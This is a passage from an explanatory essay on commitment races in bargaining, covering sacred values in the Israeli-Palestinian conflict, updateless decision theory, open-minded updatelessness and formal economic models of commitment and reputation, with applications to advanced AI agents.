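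They argue that if someone treats a thing as infinitely valuable, no concession can compensate for losing any of it, and even a small compromise is a betrayal. If both sides feel this way about the same thing, there may be no division that both can accept. They give the example of the hill in Jerusalem that is Judaism's holiest site and holds the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam. If two sides merely wanted an indivisible object, one could pay the other for it or they could draw lots. But if they hold it sacred, they may refuse both to accept payment and to risk losing it in a lottery.

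Sacred values can also constrain leaders who would like to compromise. Althaus and colleagues note that religious extremists killed both the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat because they were willing to make concessions for peace. Schelling's union leaders risked only their posts if they settled for less. Followers who would kill a leader for making concessions make his refusal very credible, but the other side may doubt that any leader could deliver the peace he promises.

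Threats also lose force. Someone whose sacred value has already been violated may feel that things cannot get worse, and so that giving in would protect nothing. Althaus and colleagues also cite imperial Japan, whose ideology arguably forbade surrender. Its government fought on after losing its navy, most of its supply lines and the city of Hiroshima. But Japan did surrender, so even this prohibition had its limit. The essay's cases show that some people hold out far longer than a calculation of costs would suggest, but not that anyone's demand is literally infinite.

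How much harm a sacred value does in bargaining depends on what it rules out. Althaus and colleagues note that a sacred commitment to human rights is much less dangerous than one to total obedience to a long list of dogmas, because people can satisfy a commitment to human rights in a large share of possible worlds. The human rights commitment resembles a fixed demand for 3 out of 10.

### Offering money for a sacred value

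*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people in a real dispute respond to compensation. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers classed people as "moral absolutists" if they said they would reject a trade whatever the benefit to their people. By this measure, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, 54% of the students about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and around 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

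Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version for settlers had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees, with a Palestinian state alongside it. A second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession was symbolic, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

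People who opposed the compromise without treating the issue as sacred objected less when the deal came with a material benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists, who did treat it as sacred, became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition when the deal also offered money or a life free of violence. This is like B refusing an offer of 3 and then getting angrier at an offer of 4.

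Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, reducing outrage in all three groups. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by almost half. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters, and among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half. The number of people falls by a smaller percentage than the odds do. If 20% of a group would otherwise have been intensely angry, halving the odds would bring that down to about 11%.

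Ginges and colleagues also found that the symbolic concessions did not seem to make the deals look more likely to succeed, which suggests that participants cared about the gesture itself. The results for violence were less uniform than those for anger. The researchers reported lower support for violence among settlers and refugees but not students, and the average effect among settlers was statistically borderline.

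Because the researchers assigned the deals at random, the differences in answers between versions are good evidence of how the wording affected each group. But the participants were answering survey questions about imaginary deals, so the results cannot show how they would act in a real negotiation with real money at stake. Earlier laboratory work, mostly with North American students, had found that people gave up supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily, and some psychologists called such values "pseudosacred". The 2007 results suggest that this does not hold for everyone in a bitter conflict.

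In a 2018 essay published by the Library of Social Science, Atran reported that material offers could backfire, drawing on work with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, also warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire. Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, so it is less independent than the number of countries suggests.

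In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod draw on interviews with leaders and on surveys to suggest several ways of overcoming the barriers that sacred values create. But symbolic concessions can also produce a standoff in which each side wants the other to go first. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who wanted an Israeli apology before he would discuss negotiating over the right of return, and a retired Israeli general who wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state before any deal.

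### Threats that people believe and promises that they doubt

A bargainer who makes a demand usually also promises that meeting it will end the matter. "Give me 7 or we both get nothing" works only if the other side believes that promise. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics have trouble making such promises believable. Someone a fanatic considers evil has every reason to believe the fanatic's threat to kill him, but may doubt an offer of protection in return for help, because he knows the fanatic thinks he deserves to suffer.

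Suppose A demands 7 of 10 units and promises to leave B the other 3. B could resist now and keep 1 unit on average. If B gives way, it gets 3 units if A keeps its promise and nothing if A doesn't. B should therefore give way only if the chance that A keeps its promise is above one-third. Making A's threat more believable doesn't change that threshold.

Althaus and colleagues give the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. The two countries went to war. Another example is Nazi Germany, which invaded the Soviet Union two years later despite their non-aggression pact. Both cases fit the argument, but Althaus and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and call the general claim only plausible.

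States without a fanatical ideology have similar difficulties. The political scientist Cebul and his co-authors cite a review of 15 prominent U.S. attempts to coerce other countries. It found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes, although most scholars think a threat's credibility depends mainly on power and a reputation for resolve. A target that expects to be punished anyway, or expects one concession to invite the next demand, has little reason to give in to anyone.

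Believable threats can prevent clashes in the base example of a commitment race, but doubtful promises bring them back, because B may no longer expect to keep the 3.

### When firmness helps

The same stubbornness can make an agent a better partner. Suppose A can lend B 4 units, which B can turn into 10, and B promises to return half. If B weighs only consequences and nobody would find out that it broke its promise, it would keep all 10. A foresees this and lends nothing. If A knows that B always keeps its word, A makes the loan and gains 1, and B gains 5. Schelling's frightened kidnapper could likewise release a prisoner he knew could not break a promise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues more generally that credible commitments can make threats more effective but can also stabilise agreements that benefit everyone.

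Shared sacred values may do something similar for whole societies. The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes a review by Atran and Ginges, who argue that religion raises trust within groups and has made large-scale cooperation possible, though it may also increase conflict with outsiders. On this view, the devotion that builds trust within a group can also make the group harder for outsiders to bargain with.

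Firm values can also deter threats, as the earlier figures for visible refusers showed, but only from agents that adjust their demands to the response they expect. A strong conviction need not be dogmatic. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

A firm rule about keeping promises is less dangerous than a firm rule about demands, because the person who receives a promise can release the agent from it, and nobody can do this for a dogmatist's demand. Promises to people outside the negotiation are riskier, since two agents who have each promised a different ally never to accept less than 7 might end up bargaining with each other. The rule also has to distinguish promises from threats, or it would support threats like the one Bentham's mugger makes.

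## Does deciding from an early standpoint end the race or start it?

A dogmatist keeps its demand whatever it learns. A careful maximiser can end up behaving the same way if it picks the policy that looks best according to its prior, meaning the probabilities it started with, and follows that policy even after it learns more. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. Some people expect updatelessness to end commitment races between advanced AI systems, and others expect it to start them.

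### Paying on a coin that has already landed

The usual illustration is a bet called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who reliably predicts choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks an agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the agent would want to be the kind that pays, because this is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying just loses $100. An ordinary agent takes the result into account and keeps its money, but the stranger can foresee this and would have given it nothing after tails. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

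The updateless agent doesn't need to sign anything before the toss, because it always does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. *The Commitment Races problem* therefore compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, and claims that consequentialists have strong incentives to go updateless as soon as possible. Schelling's house buyer bound himself on only one price, whereas an agent that rewrites itself to be updateless binds itself on every price, threat and promise it will ever meet, including those it has not yet thought about.

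Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, describes a version of the bet in which the stranger comes back a week later with the same request about the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal odds, so the updateless agent's calculation gives the same result and it pays again. At $100 a week, it would pay $5,200 in a year over a coin toss that it knows came up heads.

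### Why an updateless agent might not need to race

In the base example, A gains by committing first only because B gives way when it learns of the commitment. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Martín Soto, used similar reasoning to argue that updateless agents should never be in a commitment race. The commenter argued that agents race only when learning about each other's commitments would harm them, and that an updateless agent can always act as it would have without that knowledge. In Chicken, if the other driver had committed to going straight, an updateless agent would go straight often enough to make that driver wish they had cooperated.

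Whether this works depends on which policy is best under the agent's prior. Suppose A moves first and can predict B's policy. If B would give way, A commits to 7 and B gets 3. If B would negotiate with an A that waits but refuse an A that commits, A waits and both get 5, which would end the race. But B could also demand 7 whatever A does, and A, foreseeing this, would settle for 3. If B is a maximiser, it prefers 7 to 5, so the reasoning that protects it from bullying also leads it to bully A.

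A might also have bound itself already. Let *q* be the probability, in B's prior, that A will adapt to B's policy, and suppose that if A won't adapt, it has permanently committed to demanding 7. Giving way gets B 3 in either case, while always demanding 7 gets it 7*q* on average. Judged by its prior, B therefore does better to demand 7 whenever *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If A and B both reason this way, and each is 80% sure the other will adapt, both demand 7, expecting 5.6 on average, and both get nothing.

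How confident B has to be depends on its values. With square-root utility, B makes the demand only if *q* is above 65%, and with squared utility 18% is enough. An agent that needs only 3 can be sure of getting it by giving way, so it has no reason to demand 7. An agent that needs 6 demands 7 if it sees any chance that A will adapt. Whatever the threshold, once B has chosen the demand, it is as immovable as a dogmatist, whose firmness may come from a rule or a sacred value, because B settled on a probability early and no longer acts to correct it.

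### Choosing which information to act on

Soto argues that an updateless agent still has to choose which information its later actions will depend on before it has that information. Depending on more information lets it adapt to opponents who will not back down, but also gives others more ways to steer it. The right balance depends on what the agent believes about the others, so no single rule suits every prior. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use does not remove this tradeoff. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can still influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't using the information.

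The last example shows how more thought can look harmful. Suppose B is 80% sure that A will adapt, and could find out before fixing its policy. If B finds out in secret, it will demand 7 from an A that adapts and take 3 from an A that has already committed, for an average of 6.2, compared with 5.6 from demanding 7 without looking. But if an adaptable A notices that B will act on what it finds, A will commit as well, and B will get 3. Once B thinks there is more than a 19% chance that an adaptable A would notice, it expects, given its prior, to do better by not looking.

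If B's 80% was a careless guess and the true figure is 20%, always demanding 7 gets B only 1.4 on average, less than half of what it would get by giving way. B could discover this only through the inquiry that its prior rules out. Ordinary reflection can look just as risky, because predicting what another agent will do is a rough way of simulating it.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent afraid to learn was not updateless as he understood the term. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. It would have reason to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it for knowing something, and the punisher should lose by doing so. Soto agreed and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents in places. But the problem remains if the agent learns a fact after deciding not to act on it. Two updateless agents with different priors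 may choose policies that clash, much as two agents with different standards of fairness do.

They also disagreed about whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Soto pointed out that as a Go system improves, beating a human gets easier but beating a copy of itself does not. He thought bargaining was more like playing a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at securing a slightly larger share for themselves. Cooperation might improve faster, but he considered that an extra assumption. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences could coordinate easily from the start without falling into commitment races. Even so, he expected almost all deliberation to be mostly safe. He worried about commitments that agents make early, while their beliefs are still strange.

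Another commenter proposed that agents be updateless about what they observe but always accept the results of their own calculations. Such an agent would still pay the stranger after heads, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that anyone can sharply distinguish observation from calculation, and pointed out that other agents might not give up the advantage of ignoring calculations. For example, if B works out by reasoning alone that A will insist on 7, B gives way just as if it had seen A commit. The commenter accepted that the proposal would lose some value, but preferred that loss to the problems of being updateless about logic.

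All of this assumes that agents can predict each other better than chance. One comment noted that an agent in a contest has reason to make itself hard to simulate, and can do so by basing its choices on random numbers from a quantum source. If B did this, A could not read B's intentions, but B could not deter A either, because A cannot adapt to a policy it cannot predict.

### Choosing a decision theory as a move in the game

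The commenter who thought updateless agents need not race also suggested treating the choice of a decision theory as a strategic move. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play Chicken for them, and each program can examine the other. If Alice's program swerves whenever it finds that Bob's program always goes straight, Bob does best to write one that does this and to make it as obvious as possible. Alice should therefore choose her program with Bob's response in mind.

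In the proposed design, A's and B's programs first try to agree on an outcome that is good for both. If they fail, B's program limits A's expected payoff to what A would have received under B's idea of a good outcome, minus a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 in the base example, B would accept a demand for 7 about 64% of the time, so A would expect 4.5 from that demand and do better to ask for 5. This resembles Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game, with a stronger incentive to cooperate. B can safely learn about A's commitments, and A benefits from studying B.

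Soto also thought it important to treat the choice as strategic, but he doubted that the design would work for every prior. He was fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent can never be harmed by information, and such an agent is stuck with its prior. The order of choice matters too, because the argument assumes that Bob picks his program in response to Alice's. If Bob has already fixed a program and expects Alice to respond to it, the two can clash over programs just as they could over demands.

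Another commenter thought people want something from decision theory that it can provide only in very simple situations, because a game with several players does not reduce to a single-player problem. Soto agreed that the obstacle is fundamental, at least as theorists now model these interactions, but thought practical measures could greatly reduce it.

### An opponent Alice had not imagined

A prior can give a possibility the wrong probability or leave it out altogether. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study the second error with a game of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first, foresees her whole policy and chooses its best response. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. The predictor goes straight if she would swerve in response, but swerves if she would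 go straight regardless, so she commits to going straight.

However, some predictors go straight whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy", but the term includes predictors that have merely misjudged her. They consider it more realistic that an opponent has committed to a notion of fairness she has never thought of. If Alice had known from the start that a predictor is crazy with probability *p*, she would have expected −10*p* from always going straight and −1 from swerving when the predictor goes straight. She would have chosen to swerve if *p* was above 10%. But the possibility never occurred to her. She commits to going straight and realises that the predictor might be crazy only after it goes straight, which she thought could not happen.

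A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery, keeps to her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have started with if she had known about crazy predictors, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If she thinks she should have given crazy predictors a 50% chance, going straight was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she thinks she should have given them 5%, going straight was worth −0.5, so she goes straight and crashes. An ordinary agent would swerve in both cases, because the predictor is already going straight. Open-minded Alice revises her prior, but she is still updateless because she does not simply respond to the predictor's move.

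Her open-mindedness also lets a normal predictor exploit her. If it foresees that she will think of crazy predictors and then swerve, it goes straight, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no way of revising can both always prevent this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by the revised prior. They also define a more guarded agent that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable. In this game that agent keeps going straight and crashes into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version. Compared with a closed-minded Alice, an open-minded one does 1 worse against each normal predictor and 9 better against each crazy one, so she does better on average if more than one predictor in ten is crazy.

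The same reasoning applies to the base example. Suppose B commits to demanding 7 because it believes that everyone adapts, and then discovers that obstinate types exist. It will give way only if it thinks its prior should have put the share of obstinate types above 4/7. If a clash would also lower B's payoff by a further 20 units, that threshold falls to about 15%. An exploiter could therefore make an open-minded agent more likely to yield by threatening greater harm.

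The result depends heavily on the revised prior, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal in philosophy, keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same when a new one appears. But it does not determine how much probability Alice should give the new possibility, and an exploiter would like her to give it a lot. She could set some probability aside from the start for possibilities she has not thought of, which might make her slower to commit. She would still have to decide what to do once she thought of a specific one.

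Closed-mindedness can also make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose B is worried about clashes and commits to accepting any offer above 2 out of 10, before it has thought of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. A can then offer slightly more than 2 in every bargain.

An open-minded agent may not want to stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would choose to close its mind only if openness takes too much computation, if it might come to hold beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. Others might treat them differently because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment. Agents could then race to be the first to stop considering new possibilities.

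### What to settle before an irreversible decision

An agent could go further and commit to whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted at the start. It then has to define "wiser". If its definition includes its present rules for assigning probabilities, and it later decides that those rules are mistaken, it is still committed to them. It also needs views on how to allow for possibilities it has not conceived of, and on what another agent would have done in different circumstances. No test can fully settle such questions, so a system might excel at everything people can measure and still answer them badly. Postponing them still leaves the first systems with starting attitudes that will shape the answers their successors reach.

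Delay can also rule out good deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In its example, two great powers each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. Once one power has pulled ahead, it no longer has this reason to share.

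This deal has the same structure as the bet on the coin. Both powers gain by agreeing in advance, but the one that turns out stronger would then rather not keep the deal. An updateless power would keep it anyway. For powers that aren't updateless, Forethought considers enforcing the deal with AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer did any good.

Forethought recognises that people may bind themselves before they are wise enough, and suggests several safeguards. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone can stake at, say, 10%. Agreements could have expiry dates, although the parties might then race for the stronger position before they renegotiate. The parties could also agree to void a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judges that they reasoned badly when they made it. The model would have to distinguish mistakes in the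 original reasoning from regret at having lost. Open-minded Alice has to make the same distinction, since she may correct her prior but may not back out just because the coin landed heads.

A single agent could attach a similar clause to its demand, so that it would drop the demand if a trusted judge found the reasoning behind it unsound. The other side would then have a strong incentive to try to influence the judge, as Schelling's seller could approach the man who held the buyer's bet.

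## What do formal models predict when commitments can clash?

In the base example, each agent chose between waiting and making a single fixed demand. Economists have built models in which bargainers also choose how much to demand, how long to hold out and whether to back down despite a penalty. The models differ most in their assumptions about backing down, which largely determine whether the outcome is a clash, a long delay or a quick deal.

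### Commitments that may not hold

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) turned Schelling's informal argument into a game between two rational bargainers. Both decide at the same time whether to try to commit to a share, and which one. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and either stands firm or gives way. Each may attempt an aggressive demand in the hope that its own loss from backing down will turn out to be large and the other's small. According to *On the Limits of Disagreement* (Dutta, 2010), both demanding the whole sum can even be an equilibrium. If one agent demands everything, the other gets nothing by waiting, so it loses nothing by making the same demand.

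Clashes can occur when each agent's cost of backing down is private. Suppose A and B have both demanded 7 out of 10, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. An agent that backs down alone gets 3 minus its cost. If both back down, each gets 5 minus its cost. In equilibrium, each backs down only if its cost is below 1.5, which happens 30% of the time, so they clash 49% of the time. An agent with a cost of 2 would keep 1 unit by backing down against a firm opponent, but it stands firm because the opponent may back down.

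Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) removed the private information, so both bargainers know the size of the sum and that both are rational. Either can pay a small cost to make an irrevocable commitment. In two equilibria, one side takes everything. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they very probably fail to agree. If committing costs 0.1 in a bargain over 10, each agent demands the whole 10 with probability 98%, and they clash 96% of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.1, compared with 5 if both had waited.

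Their 2008 article also covers commitment attempts that may fail. A small chance of failure rules out the equilibria in which one side gives way. The argument assumes that each attempt holds with probability *q*, that both sides see which attempts held, and that an agent whose attempt failed accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves it.

1. Paying to commit to 5 or less is pointless. An uncommitted agent already gets 5 from another uncommitted agent, and it can take whatever a committed one leaves.
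2. That leaves waiting or demanding more than 5. Any two demands above 5 clash, so asking for 7 instead of 10 does not prevent a clash and earns less when the other side is uncommitted. An agent that commits should therefore demand everything.
3. If the other side waits, an attempt may turn 5 into 10. If the other side attempts to take everything, waiting gets nothing whenever that attempt holds, while attempting pays off when it fails. So attempting is better in both cases, as long as it costs little.

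Both agents therefore try to take everything, and they clash with probability *q*². If the share of attempts that hold rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of a clash rises from 25% to 81%, and each agent's expected payoff before costs falls from 3.75 to 0.95.

These figures are far worse than the base example's 16% ceiling on clashes, because an agent that waited in that example was sure of at least 3. Here it may get nothing, so it has no safe alternative to committing. If uncommitted agents refused to take less than 3, demands above 7 would get nothing from them and the 16% ceiling would return. The worse figures therefore depend on agents accepting almost nothing rather than walking away, as Kokotajlo's consequentialist would.

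### Commitments that expire

The predictions also depend on how long commitments last. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models bargainers who take turns making proposals. Before each proposal, both openly commit to a minimum share, at a small cost that rises with the share. The commitments bind only for that round, and if the bargainers don't reach agreement, both choose again.

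The agents then agree at once, and the responder has the advantage. Suppose a failed round would lead to an even split of 10, and the delay makes each agent's 5 worth only 4.5. The proposer will accept no less than 4.5, so the responder commits to 5.5. The proposer would gain nothing from a commitment, so it doesn't pay for one. Without commitments, the proposer would have kept the 5.5.

The agents avoid a clash because both know who will make the next proposal and neither is bound by its demand after the round ends. Miettinen and Perea note that if commitments carried over into later rounds, some of the gains from agreement would be lost. An expiry date on an AI agent's commitments could therefore help, provided the agent could not renew the same demand indefinitely.

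### When backing down gets more expensive

The models so far take as given when each side can commit. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) instead derives this from the agents' incentives. In its game, two players announce in advance what they will do when a fixed deadline arrives. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the cost of each change rises as the deadline approaches, and near the deadline it exceeds any possible gain. Both players know all the payoffs, costs and earlier announcements.

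In one example, a new firm considers entering a market that another firm already occupies. The established firm can either fight the entrant, for example with aggressive pricing, or tolerate it.

| Payoff to the established firm, payoff to the entrant | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Tolerate** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The game lasts from time 0 to time 20, and changing course at time *t* costs *t*. Leaving a fight saves the entrant 10, so it is willing to leave until time 10. The established firm gets 10 if it drives the entrant out and 5 if it tolerates it, so it is willing to start a fight until time 5. An entrant that comes in early can therefore expect to face a fight and then leave. After time 5, the established firm will no longer start a fight, but entering costs more than the 3 it would bring. The entrant therefore stays out from the start, and the established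 firm earns 12 without fighting.

Neither of the usual one-move versions gives this outcome. If the entrant moves first, it enters and the established firm tolerates it. If the established firm moves first, it has to fight to keep the entrant out and earns only 10. Caruana and Einav prove that the order of moves does not affect the result in almost all games with two players and two actions, as long as both players can revise their plans often enough.

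In this entry game, when both firms want the other to back down, the one that would gain less by backing down wins. Its cost of changing course exceeds that gain sooner, so it becomes immovable first. The other firm foresees this and backs down. Exact symmetry is an exception. If two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and their payoffs mirror each other, the result can depend on who has the last chance to move before both become immovable. Caruana and Einav treat this as a special case because any small difference in payoffs removes it. It may matter more for AI agents, since two copies of one system could have exactly the same payoffs and costs.

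The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to moderate its demands. Suppose A demands 7 out of 10 and B demands 8. A would get only 2 by giving way, while B would get 3, so A becomes immovable first and B has to accept 3. By asking for more, B has strengthened A's commitment. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds a model of bargaining on this effect. In the model, conceding carries a penalty, and bargainers' demands determine how firmly each can commit. Dutta finds that "familiar" bargainers, who would not stick to a plan if both preferred another, agree immediately.

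An agent can also gain by holding a position that it intends to abandon. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, one player has an action that is better for it whatever the other player does. If it took that action at once, the other player's best response would leave it with a payoff of only 1. It therefore starts with the worse action, which induces the other player to cooperate, and waits until the other player would lose more than it gained by changing course. It then switches to the better action and receives 13, minus a penalty of 7 for switching, for a net gain of 6. Both players foresee this, so neither is deceived.

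Uncertainty about the sum to be divided is another reason to wait. In *Preemption or Wait and See?*, each of two parties can commit to a demand before learning the sum, or wait until both know it. If early demands turn out to exceed the sum, negotiations fail. When the uncertainty is small, committing early is the better choice whatever the other side does. When it is larger, the outcome depends on the probabilities of different sums and on how risk-averse the parties are. An AI agent that became better at forecasting the stakes could therefore become quicker to commit.

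### Imitating an obstinate bargainer

All the agents in these models are maximisers. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds a small chance that either side is an obstinate type. An obstinate player *i* insists on a share *a*ᵢ. A normal player maximises its expected payoff and can pretend to be obstinate.

In the simplest version, two players divide a sum of 1, and each has one possible obstinate type. Player *i* is obstinate with probability *z*ᵢ. Both players know these probabilities, each other's discount rates and the demands an obstinate type would make, but neither knows whether the other is obstinate. A discount rate measures impatience. At 10% a month, a share is worth about 10% less if it arrives a month later. The players announce demands that add up to more than 1, and each waits for the other to concede. If *i* concedes, *j* gets its demand, *a*ⱼ, and *i* gets the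 remaining 1 − *a*ⱼ.

When two normal players bargain, one that offers a compromise shows that it is not obstinate, while the other still might be. The other does best to keep pretending to be obstinate, and Abreu and Gul prove that if the players can make offers frequently, the exposed player then gives in almost at once. Offering a compromise therefore amounts to conceding, so the players are left in a war of attrition, in which both lose by waiting and each hopes to outlast the other. Levin (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* that the results of earlier models depended heavily on who made offers and how quickly. In Abreu and Gul's model, once the players have made their opening demands, those details stop mattering when offers are frequent.

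Each normal player has to concede at a random time. If *j* knew that *i* was about to concede, it would wait, and if it knew that *i* would never concede, it would concede now. Player *i* must therefore concede at a rate λᵢ that leaves *j* indifferent between conceding now and waiting a short time *dt*.

- If *j* waits, it delays a payoff of 1 − *a*ᵢ that it could have had now. This costs it *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ)*dt*, where *r*ⱼ is its discount rate.
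- During the wait, *i* concedes with probability λᵢ*dt*. Player *j* then gets *a*ⱼ instead of 1 − *a*ᵢ, a gain of *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1.

Setting the cost equal to the expected gain and dividing by *dt* gives

λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) / (*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

If both players demand 0.7 and have a discount rate of 10% a month, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3/0.4 = 7.5% a month. Half of such bargains are still unsettled after 4.6 months.

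If the players are equally likely to be obstinate, neither has a reason to concede at the very start with more than a negligible probability. A normal player is still willing to concede immediately, so its expected payoff equals the 0.3 it would get by doing so. Two normal players together expect 0.6, and the other 40% is lost to delay. The players almost always agree in the end. If each is obstinate with probability 10%, they never agree only when both are obstinate, which happens 1% of the time.

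The loss is still 40% even if obstinate types are much rarer, because normal players imitate them at first. If each player has a 10% chance of being obstinate, nine out of ten players who open by demanding 0.7 are pretending. Obstinate players have an expected payoff of about 0.299, almost the same as the pretenders' 0.3.

### Who gives in

The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, because only normal players concede. If *i* doesn't concede at the start, the other side becomes certain that it is obstinate at time

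*T*ᵢ = −ln(*z*ᵢ)/λᵢ.

In equilibrium, both players must reach certainty at the same moment. If *i* reached it first, a normal *j* would see no point in waiting and concede immediately. Player *i* would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would break the equilibrium. The player with the larger *T* must therefore concede at the start often enough for both to reach certainty together.

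Suppose player 1 is obstinate with probability 10% and player 2 with probability 1%, while both demand 0.7 as before. Player 1 would have to hold out for about 31 months before player 2 was certain of its obstinacy, while player 2 would have to hold out for about 61. For both to reach that point at the same time, player 2 must be obstinate with probability 10% if it holds out past the start. Player 2 therefore concedes at once with probability 0.9, which raises the probability that it is obstinate from 1% to 10% if it doesn't concede. A normal player 1 expects 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and a normal player 2 still expects 0.3. Only 4% of the value is lost, and most of the rest goes to player 1, who has the stronger reputation for obstinacy.

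A player can also improve its position by demanding less, because a smaller demand raises the rate at which it must concede and so shortens its *T*. The table includes two cases in which player 1 demands 0.6 instead of 0.7. The payoffs are for normal players.

| Chance each is obstinate | Demands | Player 2 concedes at once | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 40% |
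| 10% and 1% | 0.7 and 0.7 | 90% | 0.66 | 0.30 | 4% |
| 1% and 1% | 0.6 and 0.7 | 68% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 0.6 and 0.7 | 82% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 5% |

The last two rows show why Abreu and Gul reach a more optimistic conclusion when there are many kinds of obstinate type. Normal players can then choose which type to imitate, and the more moderate demand is the stronger one. As obstinate types become rare, the players move towards compatible demands and the delay disappears. They share the sum in proportion to their patience, so two equally patient players get half each, and one that is twice as patient as the other gets two-thirds. Delay also disappears with only a few kinds of type, except in special cases such as the symmetric one in which the only obstinate demand on either side is 0.7.

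A war of attrition can arise without obstinate types. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) derive one from commitments that lapse at random. A negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one, so each side has a reason to hold out in case the other's commitment lapses first.

### What people do in these games

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types into a bargaining game. Some subjects imitated those types, broadly as the theory predicts, while others made opening demands that accommodated an obstinate type.

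Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let people make binding commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders used commitments to gain an advantage, but less than theory predicts. A responder who alone can commit in advance has the same incentives as a proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game, yet responders' commitments were less aggressive than proposers' offers. People seem to feel the temptation that the models describe, but act on it less than the models predict. An AI system that maximised its payoff more consistently than people do might behave more as the models predict.

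### What the models imply about values

The models support part of Kokotajlo's worry. In Crawford's model and in Ellingsen and Miettinen's, agents that want only the highest payoff make incompatible commitments, even though everyone is rational. In Abreu and Gul's, such agents copy dogmatists who may not be present. But none of these models compares maximisers with agents that have other kinds of values. The dogmatists don't race, because they never choose their demands. Abreu and Gul assume how common the dogmatists are and what they want, but leave open where they come from, which is a question about selection.

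The loss depends heavily on what the dogmatists demand. If every dogmatist demanded 0.5, a maximiser that imitated one would also demand half, and two such players would agree at once. When two players have equal reputations and both demand a share *a*, the loss is 2*a* − 1, which rises from 10% at a demand of 0.55 to 80% at 0.9. A population with a few fair-minded dogmatists would therefore be much safer than one with a few greedy ones, even if the maximisers in both had exactly the same values.

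Abreu and Gul assume that players are risk-neutral. Their calculation is easy to repeat for the utility functions used earlier, with a discount rate of 10% a month, obstinate types equally rare on both sides, and both players demanding 7 out of 10.

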